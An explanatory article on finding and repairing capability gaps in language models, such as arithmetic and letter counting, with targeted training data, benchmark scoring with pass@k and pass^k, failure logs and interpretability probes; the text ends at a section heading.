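# Repairing capability gaps in language models with targeted training data

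## What a capability gap is and how training data is used to repair it

A capability gap is a kind of task on which a language model fails much more often than its general ability would suggest. For example, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, describe models that write convincing mathematical reasoning and then conclude that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls capabilities "jagged" when the same system does well on difficult tests but fails at some basic tasks.

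Developers often repair a capability gap with more training. They collect questions that the model gets wrong, write or select similar examples with correct answers, train the model on them, and check whether it still fails. Examples chosen or written for this purpose are corrective data. It is hard to tell whether the model has learned a skill that carries over to new questions or only the answers it saw. Arithmetic is convenient for studying this difference because new problems are easy to generate, a program can check every answer, and a short rule covers an unlimited number of cases.

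### How a model acquires its abilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a digit. A program called a tokenizer splits text into these units. Dutulescu and colleagues note that Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a single token for each number of up to three digits. The number 592 is therefore three tokens in a Qwen model and one in a newer Llama model. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts from September 2026 that fit the three-digit grouping in two Claude models. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) notes that the way a tokenizer splits digits changes arithmetic accuracy.

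A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its processing units, and training adjusts them. Nobody writes a rule for multiplication into the weights, so there is no line of code to correct when the model multiplies incorrectly.

Pretraining is the first stage and needs the most data and computing power. The model predicts each token in a vast amount of text from the tokens before it, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable.

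Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the model now trains on a much smaller set of chosen questions and answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that fine-tuning on examples works token by token, while reinforcement learning from human feedback works on the response as a whole and also discourages bad responses. In arithmetic, a program can score answers without a human by comparing the final number with the right one.

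### What counts as a capability gap

One wrong answer does not establish a gap. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over a group of test questions that have in common the information the model has to work from, the task, the operations that lead to the answer, and the form the answer must take. A weakness is repeated failure across such a group. A model that gets 592 × 392 wrong may have a gap in multiplying two three-digit numbers without written steps, but only if it repeatedly fails on questions of that kind. There is no standard threshold for how much failure is "much more than general ability would suggest", so this remains a judgement. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026), from Microsoft, uses the term slightly differently, for the abilities that a training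 set fails to support.

Missing facts are a different problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) separates errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from errors that arise because the model represents a task poorly, such as miscounting letters. No pattern connects one stranger's birthday with another's, so adding one to the training data doesn't help the model with the other. Letter counting and multiplication do follow patterns, so a repair should also work on new cases, and something has gone wrong if it doesn't.

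Unwanted behaviour is a different problem, because the model has the ability but uses it in a way the developer dislikes. In Lambert's example, a person panicking about a presentation could get either a curt reply or a warm one with much the same advice. Developers shape this kind of tone and manner by training on human preferences, where the "correct" reply is the one people like better.

The last of these, the occasional slip, is the easiest to mistake for a capability gap. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 136 variant families, each consisting of a simple question and three close variations that require the same skill. Every model answered every question six times. They then calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct. The two diverge quickly as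 k grows. If a model has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt, its pass@4 is 99.99% and its pass^4 is about 66%.

Each model made four attempts at each of the four questions in a family. Every model got at least one answer right in 98.5% or more of families, but the share of families in which a model got all sixteen right ranged from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra down to 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

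Even the consistent failures were mostly narrow. A model that lacks a skill should fail every question in a family, but failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variations. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, had a pass^4 of 93.8% on single questions. If its failures on different questions were unrelated, it would get all sixteen attempts right in 77.4% of families (0.938⁴), and it did so in 80.5%, only slightly more. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation but made few errors on the other three questions, which suggests something odd about that variation's wording or picture rather than a general inability.

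This evidence is biased toward stray failures because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly and that most people could solve. The comparison with unrelated errors also covers only the twelve best models. Still, a developer who writes corrective data for every failed question will probably write much of it for failures that are not capability gaps.

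### The repair process

Repairs differ in scale and in how much of the work other models do, but the order of the work is much the same:

1. Developers collect failures, from benchmarks, from users, or from tests they write for the purpose.
2. They name the category, stating what the failed questions have in common and where the trouble stops.
3. They look for the cause. The model may lack a concept, lose track over several steps, misread the question, or put a correct answer in a form that the scoring program rejects.
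4. They make corrective data. People can write it and programs can generate it. Often a stronger model, the teacher, writes examples for the model under repair, the student.
5. They train the model on it, by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.
6. They test on new cases with a held-out test, a set of questions that they kept out of training and use only for measurement. To find out whether the aim mattered, they can compare the result with an untargeted control, a model that received the same amount of similar data without the aim.
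7. They check for damage, above all for forgetting, the loss of an existing ability through further training.

*Programming with Data* (Pan, Xu et al., 2026) describes this as debugging. Training data corresponds to source code, training to compilation, and a benchmark to the test suite, so a failed test leads to a patch in the data. The system first extracts concepts, relations between concepts, and chains of reasoning from textbooks and similar documents. It builds the initial training examples from the concepts and relations, and the test questions from the chains, so that reciting a training example should never be enough to pass. When the model fails a question, the system classifies the failure as a concept gap (the model lacks or confuses a concept) or a reasoning deficit (the model knows the concepts but combines them wrongly). For a concept gap, it adds examples that contrast the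 confused ideas; for a reasoning deficit, it adds worked solutions. Each patch also includes some older material that the model has already mastered, to protect against forgetting.

Training a model differs from editing a program because training on multiplication adjusts weights that the model also uses for other tasks, while a programmer can edit one function without changing the text of the others.

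Developers in a hurry will skip looking for the cause of a gap, but an example from Li and colleagues shows why it matters. Further pretraining had improved one of their models on nearly every benchmark but cut its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, by almost half. When they read the outputs, they found that the model frequently gave the correct answer and then kept writing. A setting in the training code had excluded the end-of-text token from the objective, so the model had stopped learning when to finish. Restoring the token raised the score from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the further pretraining, with no change to the data, although the low score had seemed to call for more reasoning data.

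When they applied the same procedure to competition mathematics, it led to the opposite conclusion, tracing the weakness to particular combinations of operations, such as tracking constraints while handling boundary cases. Training on examples that targeted those combinations raised the share of AIME 2026 problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts from zero to 26.67%, or eight of thirty. Because this measure is very lenient, the result is better evidence that the data addressed the right weakness than that the model had become reliable.

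### One corrected product and three possible lessons

Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, asked two versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, to multiply 592 by 392 without first writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought). The answer is 232,064. Both versions confidently produced the first digit, 2, which in general depends on the whole calculation. But each produced the last digit, 4, in only about a fifth of samples, although it requires only 2 × 2. Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models take a shortcut by rounding the problem to 600 × 400 = 240,000, which gives the right first digit but not the last.

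This example is old, and the strongest models have since improved. GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen attempts right in 98.3% of the mathematical and symbolic families in *Humanity's First Exam*. The example is useful because it is small enough to follow from start to finish.

Suppose a developer now fine-tunes the model on the corrected line, 592 × 392 = 232,064. With one token per digit, the answer is six predictions, starting with 2 after the equals sign, then 3, and so on to the final 4. Any change to the weights that makes those six digits more probable satisfies the training objective, which does not include carrying or partial products. The model could fit the example equally well by learning at least three different things: this one answer, a pattern that works for three-digit numbers, or multiplication.

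| Problem after training | Correct answer | If it learned this answer | If it learned a three-digit pattern | If it learned multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 592 × 392 | 232,064 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 593 × 392 | 232,456 | No better than before; perhaps 232,064 again | Correct | Correct |
| 59,217 × 39,284 | 2,326,280,628 | No better than before | No better than before | Correct |

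Repeating the original question doesn't help the developer work out what the model learned, because it would answer correctly whether it had memorised the answer, learned a pattern that works for three-digit numbers, or learned multiplication. Changing one digit shows whether the model only memorised the answer. Only a test with longer numbers can distinguish the three-digit pattern from multiplication. Success on problems longer than any in the training data is called length generalisation.

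Real models will not match one column exactly. A model that relies on a pattern may get some digits of the answer right and others wrong. A model that has learned the full procedure may also do worse on longer numbers because they give it more chances to make a mistake. Schoolbook multiplication takes nine single-digit products for a pair of three-digit numbers and 25 for a pair of five-digit numbers. If each product were correct 99% of the time and nothing else went wrong, accuracy would be about 91% on the shorter problems and 78% on the longer ones. A moderate drop in accuracy on longer numbers is therefore consistent with having learned the procedure, but a collapse is much harder to reconcile with it.

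### Why memorising cannot be enough

The distinction still matters when a developer trains on many examples, because the number of possible multiplication problems grows quickly with the number of digits. There are 900 three-digit numbers, from 100 to 999, which give 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs to multiply. The 90,000 five-digit numbers give 8.1 billion.

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on up to 64,800 multiplications of three- to five-digit numbers. That many distinct examples would cover 8% of the possible pairs if all were three-digit problems, but only about 0.0008%, or one pair in 125,000, if all were five-digit problems. A model that memorized every example but could not otherwise multiply would score about 8% on random three-digit problems in the first case and almost zero on random five-digit problems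 in the second. Treating 592 × 392 and 392 × 592 as the same problem would roughly double the coverage, but both scores would still be low.

Adding more examples does not cover the multiplication of ever longer numbers, because each digit added to both numbers multiplies the count of possible pairs by 100. A complete table would need 8.1 billion entries for five-digit numbers and 810 billion for six-digit numbers. The schoolbook method needs only a table of 100 single-digit products and a procedure for carrying and adding.

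Because the training data contains 8% of three-digit problems, a test of 1,000 random ones would include about 80 that the model had already seen. The presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data is called contamination. The developer has to remove those 80 problems from the test for the score to be meaningful.

A score far above 8% on the remaining problems would rule out pure memorising of whole answers, but it would not show that the model had learned to multiply, because parts of the answer are much easier to learn than the whole. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, which form only 100 combinations. A random set of 64,800 examples contains each combination about 648 times, even though it covers only a tiny fraction of five-digit problems. Deng and colleagues argue that their models learned shortcuts of this kind.

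## How failures are found in released models

Developers can repair only the gaps they know about. Once a model has users, developers learn of failures from complaints, social media posts and conversation logs. They can also write tests in advance or search for errors themselves. These sources reveal quite different mistakes.

### Complaints and widely shared mistakes

User complaints come from work that people wanted done. Most give only an impression, such as that the model has got worse, but a few include an example that someone else can rerun.

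In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that its answers had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these reports to three changes in the product. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. A new instruction told the model to limit most final answers to 100 words. None of these changes altered the model's weights, so corrective data would have been the wrong remedy.

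The complaints were right, but Anthropic's staff could not at first tell them from the normal variation in feedback, or reproduce the problems in their own use or with their tests. The three changes had reached different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. The instruction about length had gone through several weeks of testing without a visible loss, but when staff ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic gives most of the credit to users who sent feedback from inside the tool or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

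Anthropic had similar trouble the year before. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said its tests had missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback.

Mistakes that spread on social media, such as models miscounting the letters in a word, are usually posted with the exact question, so a developer can try it again. But people share these mistakes because they look absurd coming from a capable system, so an error like a wrong digit in the middle of the answer to a long multiplication rarely spreads.

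Users rarely complain about arithmetic errors. Someone who asks a model for 592 × 392 usually doesn't know the answer, so 231,964 looks as plausible as the correct answer, 232,064.

### Logs of real use

Conversation logs can reveal failures that a developer would miss by watching only for user complaints. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than the ones in the logs, labelled each conversation and found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, such as a complaint, a correction or an expression of frustration. Another 12% were visible and 9% were mixed.

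The 79% needs careful interpretation, though, because in 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to object. Among conversations with more than one user message, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The most common type of invisible failure was the "walkaway", in which the user ends the conversation abruptly and without explanation, but a satisfied user may leave in the same way.

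Many of these failures are not capability gaps either. In a "silent mismatch", for instance, the model gives a plausible answer to a different request from the one the user meant. The type most relevant to arithmetic is the "confidence trap", in which the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message conversations to see whether the pattern still held. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. They report that the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. This is weak evidence, because the users never saw the new answers and could not have reacted to them.

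Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can check the result. A list built from visible failures will therefore lean towards programming and away from subjects where users can't easily spot an error. Logs don't include correct answers, so a person or another model has to judge each reply. Arithmetic is an exception, since a program could recompute every product in the logs. The logs would still be missing the calculations that people have stopped giving the model because they no longer trust it.

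### Tests written in advance

A tester can also begin with the abilities that a model ought to have. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) set out a well-known method for this in *Beyond Accuracy*. They called it CheckList and designed it for the narrower language systems of the time, such as programs that classify a review as positive or negative. The tester fills in a grid with abilities, such as handling negation, along one side and three types of test along the other:

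- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with known answers. For arithmetic, it could be a few hundred products of two-digit numbers.
- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference. The model should give the same answer to 592 × 392 and 392 × 592, or to a word problem in which the shopper has a different name.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. If the price of one item goes up, the total should too.

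CheckList uses templates to turn each test idea into many questions, which gives a failure rate for every cell in its grid of capabilities and test types. A failure rate comes much closer to describing a capability gap than a complaint does, because it covers a whole group of questions and counts successes as well as failures. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

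Testers who work from a list of abilities can only find failures in the abilities they thought to include. Someone who lists addition and multiplication, but not comparing decimals, won't discover that a model ranks 9.11 above 9.9.

### Searching for errors

People or programs can also keep trying questions until the model fails. This is easy to automate for arithmetic, where a program can generate multiplication problems with increasingly long numbers, check every answer and record where accuracy drops. In most other subjects, someone has to confirm that the question is fair and the reference answer is correct. The result is a set of confirmed failures, which depends on the rules the searchers adopted.

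Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge from early 2025, shows how much those rules matter. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, and the organisers rejected any that a leading model could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). The research group Epoch AI reports that the remaining questions then went through two rounds of expert review. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% on the finished exam reflects the filter as much as the model's ability.

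The organisers also rejected questions that were too simple. In *Writing Humanity's Last Exam* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), one contributor describes asking models for hyperfactorials. The hyperfactorial of n is 1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × nⁿ, so the hyperfactorial of 4 is 27,648. Every model failed for some fairly low values of n, but the judges rejected the question because the exam did not accept straightforward calculations, even when all the models got them wrong. The rejected question may well have exposed a capability gap in arithmetic.

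### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, tests for the simple failures that the older exam excluded. Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes people had shared widely on X and Reddit after new model releases. They added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions. They sorted these into 23 narrow abilities, then wrote new questions for each.

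At least one of five models had to fail each new "seed" question at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and it had to be surprising that an advanced model would fail it. Kelly and colleagues then wrote four variations of each seed, keeping a variation only if at least one of seven models failed it. This left 315 families of five questions.

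Four people attempted each seed question without calculators or other aids, and 64 families were removed because fewer than three people solved the seed question. Kelly and colleagues then reviewed the 251 families that passed and discarded 115 of them (46%), for reasons such as ambiguous wording or pictures, wrong reference answers, or variations that had changed the task. Failures collected less carefully will probably include many faulty questions, and corrective data with a wrong answer would teach the model the error.

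After dropping one variation from each remaining family, they had 136 families of four, or 544 questions. They published 112 questions, about 20%, and kept the other 432 private.

#### How the scoring works

The exam estimates pass@k (at least one of k attempts correct) and pass^k (all k correct) from six answers to each question. If a model gives c correct answers out of n, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

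pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets five of its six answers right. Of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, five leave out the wrong one, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33.3%. Every choice of four contains at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%.

| Correct answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
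|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Family pass^4 is the chance of getting all sixteen answers right, calculated as the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores. A model gives 24 answers to each family. One wrong answer lowers the family's score to 33.3%, and one wrong answer on each of two questions lowers it to 11.1%.

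Family pass@4 is just as extreme in the other direction, since it requires only one correct answer out of sixteen. A model could fail three of the four questions every time and still score 100%.

#### Results

The top five of the 18 models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%. Their average family pass^4 was 85.8%.

Pass@4 on single questions is a better guide to whether models lack an underlying ability than family pass@4, which is easy to score well on. Single-question pass@4 was 97% to 98% for the top five models, which leaves 2% to 3% of questions that they almost never got right. Kelly and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude from the near-perfect family pass@4 that leading models rarely fail for lack of the underlying ability.

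A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five did much better because their errors repeat on the same questions. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a pass@1 of 97.8%. With unrelated errors, its pass^4 on single questions would have been about 91.5%, but it was 97.5% because the model got nearly every question either right all six times or wrong all six times.

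Errors cluster much less across the variations in a family, as Gemini 4 Carbon's scores showed earlier. A developer can easily reproduce and study a question that the model fails every time, but the failure gives little reason to suspect a gap in the whole skill.

About 73% of the wrong answers were visual perception errors. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Visual errors were common partly because 79 of the 136 families include images, but models also did worse on those families. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

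The order was reversed for people, who did best on the visual seeds (84%) and worst on the mathematical and language ones (76% and 77%). The models averaged 98% on mathematical seeds and 83% on visual ones. Intuition about what is easy is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail. On the seeds that made it into the final exam, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, and each of the top five models scored higher than that on the exam as a whole. Nobody measured how consistently one person would answer the same questions if asked repeatedly.

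The exam barely tests arithmetic. Only three families, twelve questions in total, cover general arithmetic, and they are limited to basic sums and money, so a model that gets every long multiplication wrong could still rank first. The review removed every family from a separate category for calculations with dates and times.

The list of failures depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. In the broader mathematical category, which has 40 families, Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 97.5% with high reasoning effort and 55.1% with low effort. On visual questions, the same change made a difference of only 3.1 points. A developer who collected failures at low effort would see a large gap in symbolic tasks, but more reasoning would close most of it without new training data.

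Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 cases the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer. Someone who looked only at the final answers would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

Of the 5,823 failed attempts, 3% were refusals and 2% ran out of space before reaching an answer. More examples of correct counting would not help with either problem. Refusals alone lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%.

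### Grouping failed answers automatically

A developer with thousands of failed answers can't read them all, so another model often sorts them. It takes the question, the failed answer and the correct answer if there is one, and returns a label. The developer then counts the labels. More elaborate systems compile a profile of each model's skills or arrange the questions in a tree of capabilities.

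The 73% figure for visual perception comes from this kind of sorting. Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed response for each of 1,492 combinations of model and question and assigned it a main cause. Kelly and colleagues assumed that a model's other wrong answers to the same question had the same cause. They checked some labels by hand, but not systematically. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling, it chose the same cause 84% of the time and put visual perception at 72%, so the broad finding does not depend on which of the two models is used.

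Two models can agree on a label and still both be wrong. Potts and Sudhof tried several ways of using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to label conversations. When the models read the conversations themselves, they agreed on whether and how a conversation had failed in 86% of cases. When they saw only a short report of signals, such as the user expressing frustration, agreement rose to 94%, and Potts and Sudhof adopted this method. But a short report gives the models less to disagree about, and both will repeat any mistake in it.

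A label also describes how an answer looks, which may have little to do with why the model gave it. A group called "arithmetic errors" could contain lost carries, misread images and correct results that the model copied incorrectly. The size of a group also means little without the number of attempts. Fifty failed multiplications in sixty attempts are a much more serious problem than fifty in ten thousand.

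### Selection bias in lists of failures

Suppose that five models each have a 95% chance of getting any question right, with no question harder than another. Researchers give each model four attempts at every question and keep the questions that any model gets wrong at least once. With twenty attempts per question, they would keep about 64% of the questions (1 − 0.95²⁰). These failures would be due to chance, so each model would still get 95% of the answers right if it were tested on the kept questions again, even though the list would seem to show the models' weaknesses.

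Real questions differ in difficulty, so a filter like this also selects questions that really are harder for the models. Both effects make failure look more common than it is in ordinary use. The 85.8% average on *Humanity's First Exam* therefore does not estimate how reliably models handle everyday questions, and Kelly and colleagues do not claim that it does. A developer would need a random sample of users' questions to estimate that, including questions the model gets right.

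Selection also distorts comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 was on the panel of models used to select the questions, and its pass@1 was 84.5%, against 97.8% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model is surely better, but some of the difference exists because the researchers chose questions that GPT-5.5 or the other panel models had failed. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the researchers finished writing questions, so comparisons among those 16 should be less biased.

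The exam will probably keep this bias as it grows, because a public competition is collecting everyday questions that current models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The competition runs until 15 December 2026 and offers $50,000 in merchandise prizes, and winning entries may shape future versions. It is a good way to find new failures, but it can't show how common they are.

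Publishing a failure also risks contamination. Later training data may include the question together with the right answer, and a correct reply from the next model is then weak evidence that the model has improved. Kelly and colleagues keep most of their questions private for this reason.

Models can also fail because a question looks familiar. In 8% of the wrong answers on the exam, the model overlooked a changed detail, either solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. Training a model on a famous riddle and its answer could therefore correct its answer to that riddle but make it worse at altered versions.

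## Finding out why a model fails

A model that gets 592 × 392 wrong may have seen too little multiplication in training, or it may be able to multiply but do so inconsistently. The wrong answer looks the same either way. At least five causes are easy to confuse this way, and extra training examples are the right fix for only some of them.

| Cause | Check | Should more examples help? |
|---|---|---|
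| The product sent the question to a weaker model | Find out which model answered, then ask the stronger one directly | Not if they go to the stronger model, which may have no gap |
| The input hides information that the task needs | Give the model the same information in another form, such as a word spelled letter by letter | Partly |
| The model has the ability but uses it unreliably | Ask many times, and let the model write out its steps | Yes, and a few may be enough |
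| Training included too few examples | Add some, and compare the result with an untargeted control | Yes |
| Training included examples, but the model did not learn them | Test the model on its own training data | Only after fixing whatever blocked the learning |

A single failure can have several of these causes. It makes sense to check first which model gave the answer, since that is the easiest check.

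### A question that went to a weaker model

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video that a content creator known as Husk posted in September 2026. Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, although the word has four. It spelled the word aloud correctly, letter by letter, but still gave three as the total, and it did not change its answer when Husk corrected it several times. ChatGPT also said that it was running on GPT-6, OpenAI's strongest model line at the time.

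An OpenAI employee told Husk that voice mode was still using an older model, GPT-Live-1. This model can pass a question to a stronger one, but it did not do so in the video. Husk asked why it wouldn't do that when a user disputes the answer, and the employee called this a "good point".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time, and decides many times per second whether to talk, wait or interrupt. When a question needs a web search or deeper reasoning, GPT-Live delegates the work to a frontier model and keeps the conversation going. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported at the launch that the voice models would route queries to OpenAI's latest text models, which a reader could easily take to mean all queries. GPT-Live probably treated counting the letters in a short word as too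 simple to delegate.

The video therefore provides evidence about GPT-Live-1 but very little about GPT-6. A developer with access to the logs could confirm this in minutes by looking up which model answered and asking the stronger model the same question several times. Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't work, as the video shows.

If the stronger model gets the question right, it doesn't need more training on letter counting. OpenAI could train the voice model either to count letters or to delegate to the stronger model whenever a user disputes an answer. Both repairs need examples, but training it to delegate would also help with other questions the voice model gets wrong.

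### Letters inside tokens

The most popular explanation for miscounted letters is tokenization. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a code for each piece instead of its letters. The split also changes with capital letters, spaces and punctuation. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing the word, which together use 22 different tokens. The model has to learn how each of these tokens is spelled.

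Tokenization makes counting letters harder, but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. "Strawberry", for example, has one in "str", none in "aw" and two in "berry". A vocabulary has a limited number of tokens, so a model could in principle store the letter counts for all of them and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. Models do learn some information about the letters in tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, found that a classifier could use a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a model, to tell whether the token contained a particular letter.

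To test whether tokenization was the cause, Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, forced the tokenizer to split the word in question into single-letter tokens. The models did no better, and some did worse, so Xu and Ma rejected tokenization as the cause. But words in that form were rare in the models' training data, and the unfamiliar input may have cancelled out any benefit. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, raise this objection to experiments that split words by inserting extra characters.

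Uzan and Pinter left the words intact and looked for properties that predicted mistakes in seven models. The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to accuracy in counting a letter (an average correlation of −0.05). Models made more counting mistakes when the letter appeared more often (−0.31). They were also less accurate at finding the position of a letter's first appearance when the token containing it was longer (−0.23). Tokens therefore seem to interfere more with locating letters than with counting them.

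Counting whole items in a list shows even less sign of a tokenization problem. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that every model tested was 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate on lists of random strings than on the comparison lists, even though each random string took about four times as many tokens. But random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

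Correlations can't establish what causes the errors, so the experiment by Rabe and colleagues is more informative. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same text in the same order, with the spelling of every token built into the embeddings of one model in each pair. They tested one pair on spelling, with roughly 900 million weights in each model. Building in the spelling raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% at counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% at naming the letter in a given position. Neither model could reverse a word. Missing spelling information therefore caused some of the errors, but the model with built-in spelling still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, so it also had trouble using the letters.

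Rabe and colleagues accept that an ordinary model can learn to spell its tokens from the right examples, but the examples have to cover a very large vocabulary. In November 2025, they found that leading models counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly but could still fail on misspelled versions and invented words. They suspect that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. Adding only that question to the training data will fix only the model's answer to that question.

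Hidden letters can't fully explain the "seventeen" video either, because ChatGPT had already spelled out the word when it repeated the wrong count.

### Abilities that a model uses unreliably

Xu and Ma found that models counted much more accurately when they reasoned in writing before answering. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of 500 words when it answered directly. With written reasoning, it got every question right in all of their counting tasks. Its weights were the same both times, so it already had the ability and was failing to use it. Xu and Ma also tried fine-tuning models on counting and putting solved examples in the prompt, but neither was as reliable.

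Another simple check is to ask the model the same question several times. *Humanity's First Exam* showed with its pass^k results that many failures come from questions a model sometimes gets right. An occasional correct letter count is weak evidence of ability, because there are only a few plausible answers to guess from. The check works much better for multiplication. A model is very unlikely to guess a product like 232,064, so even one correct answer in twenty suggests that it can sometimes work out the product, unless it has memorised the answer.

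*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for ability that open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters have but don't use. The models had to say immediately whether a letter appeared one, two or three times in a word. Most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models usually answered "1" regardless of the word.

Datta and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct count from a model's internal activity. In most layers, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on words that were not in their training data. They were often right even when the model went on to give the wrong count. Their accuracy dropped at the point where the model produces its answer, and the last layers pushed the model further towards its default reply. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability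 of "1" by about 30%.

These results suggest that the information was present and the model failed to use it. However, Datta and colleagues trained each probe on labelled words, so the probe may have learned to work out the count from spelling information that the model never combined. They also did not test whether fine-tuning would correct the problem.

#### Bringing out an ability or teaching a new one

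*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes further training that makes a behaviour more likely when the model can already produce it (elicitation) from further training that adds behaviours the model couldn't produce before (creation). The paper argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so a developer can't tell from the training method which has happened.

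The starting score may not help, because a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can both score zero. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model has to absorb from the training data. Before the model trains on each example, they record how unexpected it finds the correct answer. If the model gives that answer probability p, the value is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 5 bits for one in 32. After training, they measure the average for new questions. The excess description length is then:

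EDL = (total bits for the n training examples, each measured before the model trained on it) − n × (average bits per new question after training)

Suppose two models train on 1,000 examples. Both start at 5 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 71%. The first drops straight from 5 bits to 0.5 after 20 examples, and the second does so after 800. Their EDLs are therefore 20 × 4.5 = 90 bits and 800 × 4.5 = 3,600 bits. The first model's lower EDL suggests that it already had most of the ability.

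This is not proof because, as Donoway and colleagues note, a rapid early improvement may come from learning the format of the answers, and a single example can sometimes reveal a lot about an unfamiliar rule. They illustrate the measure with toy models, so a developer would still have to work out what counts as a low value for a real model.

### Too few examples in training

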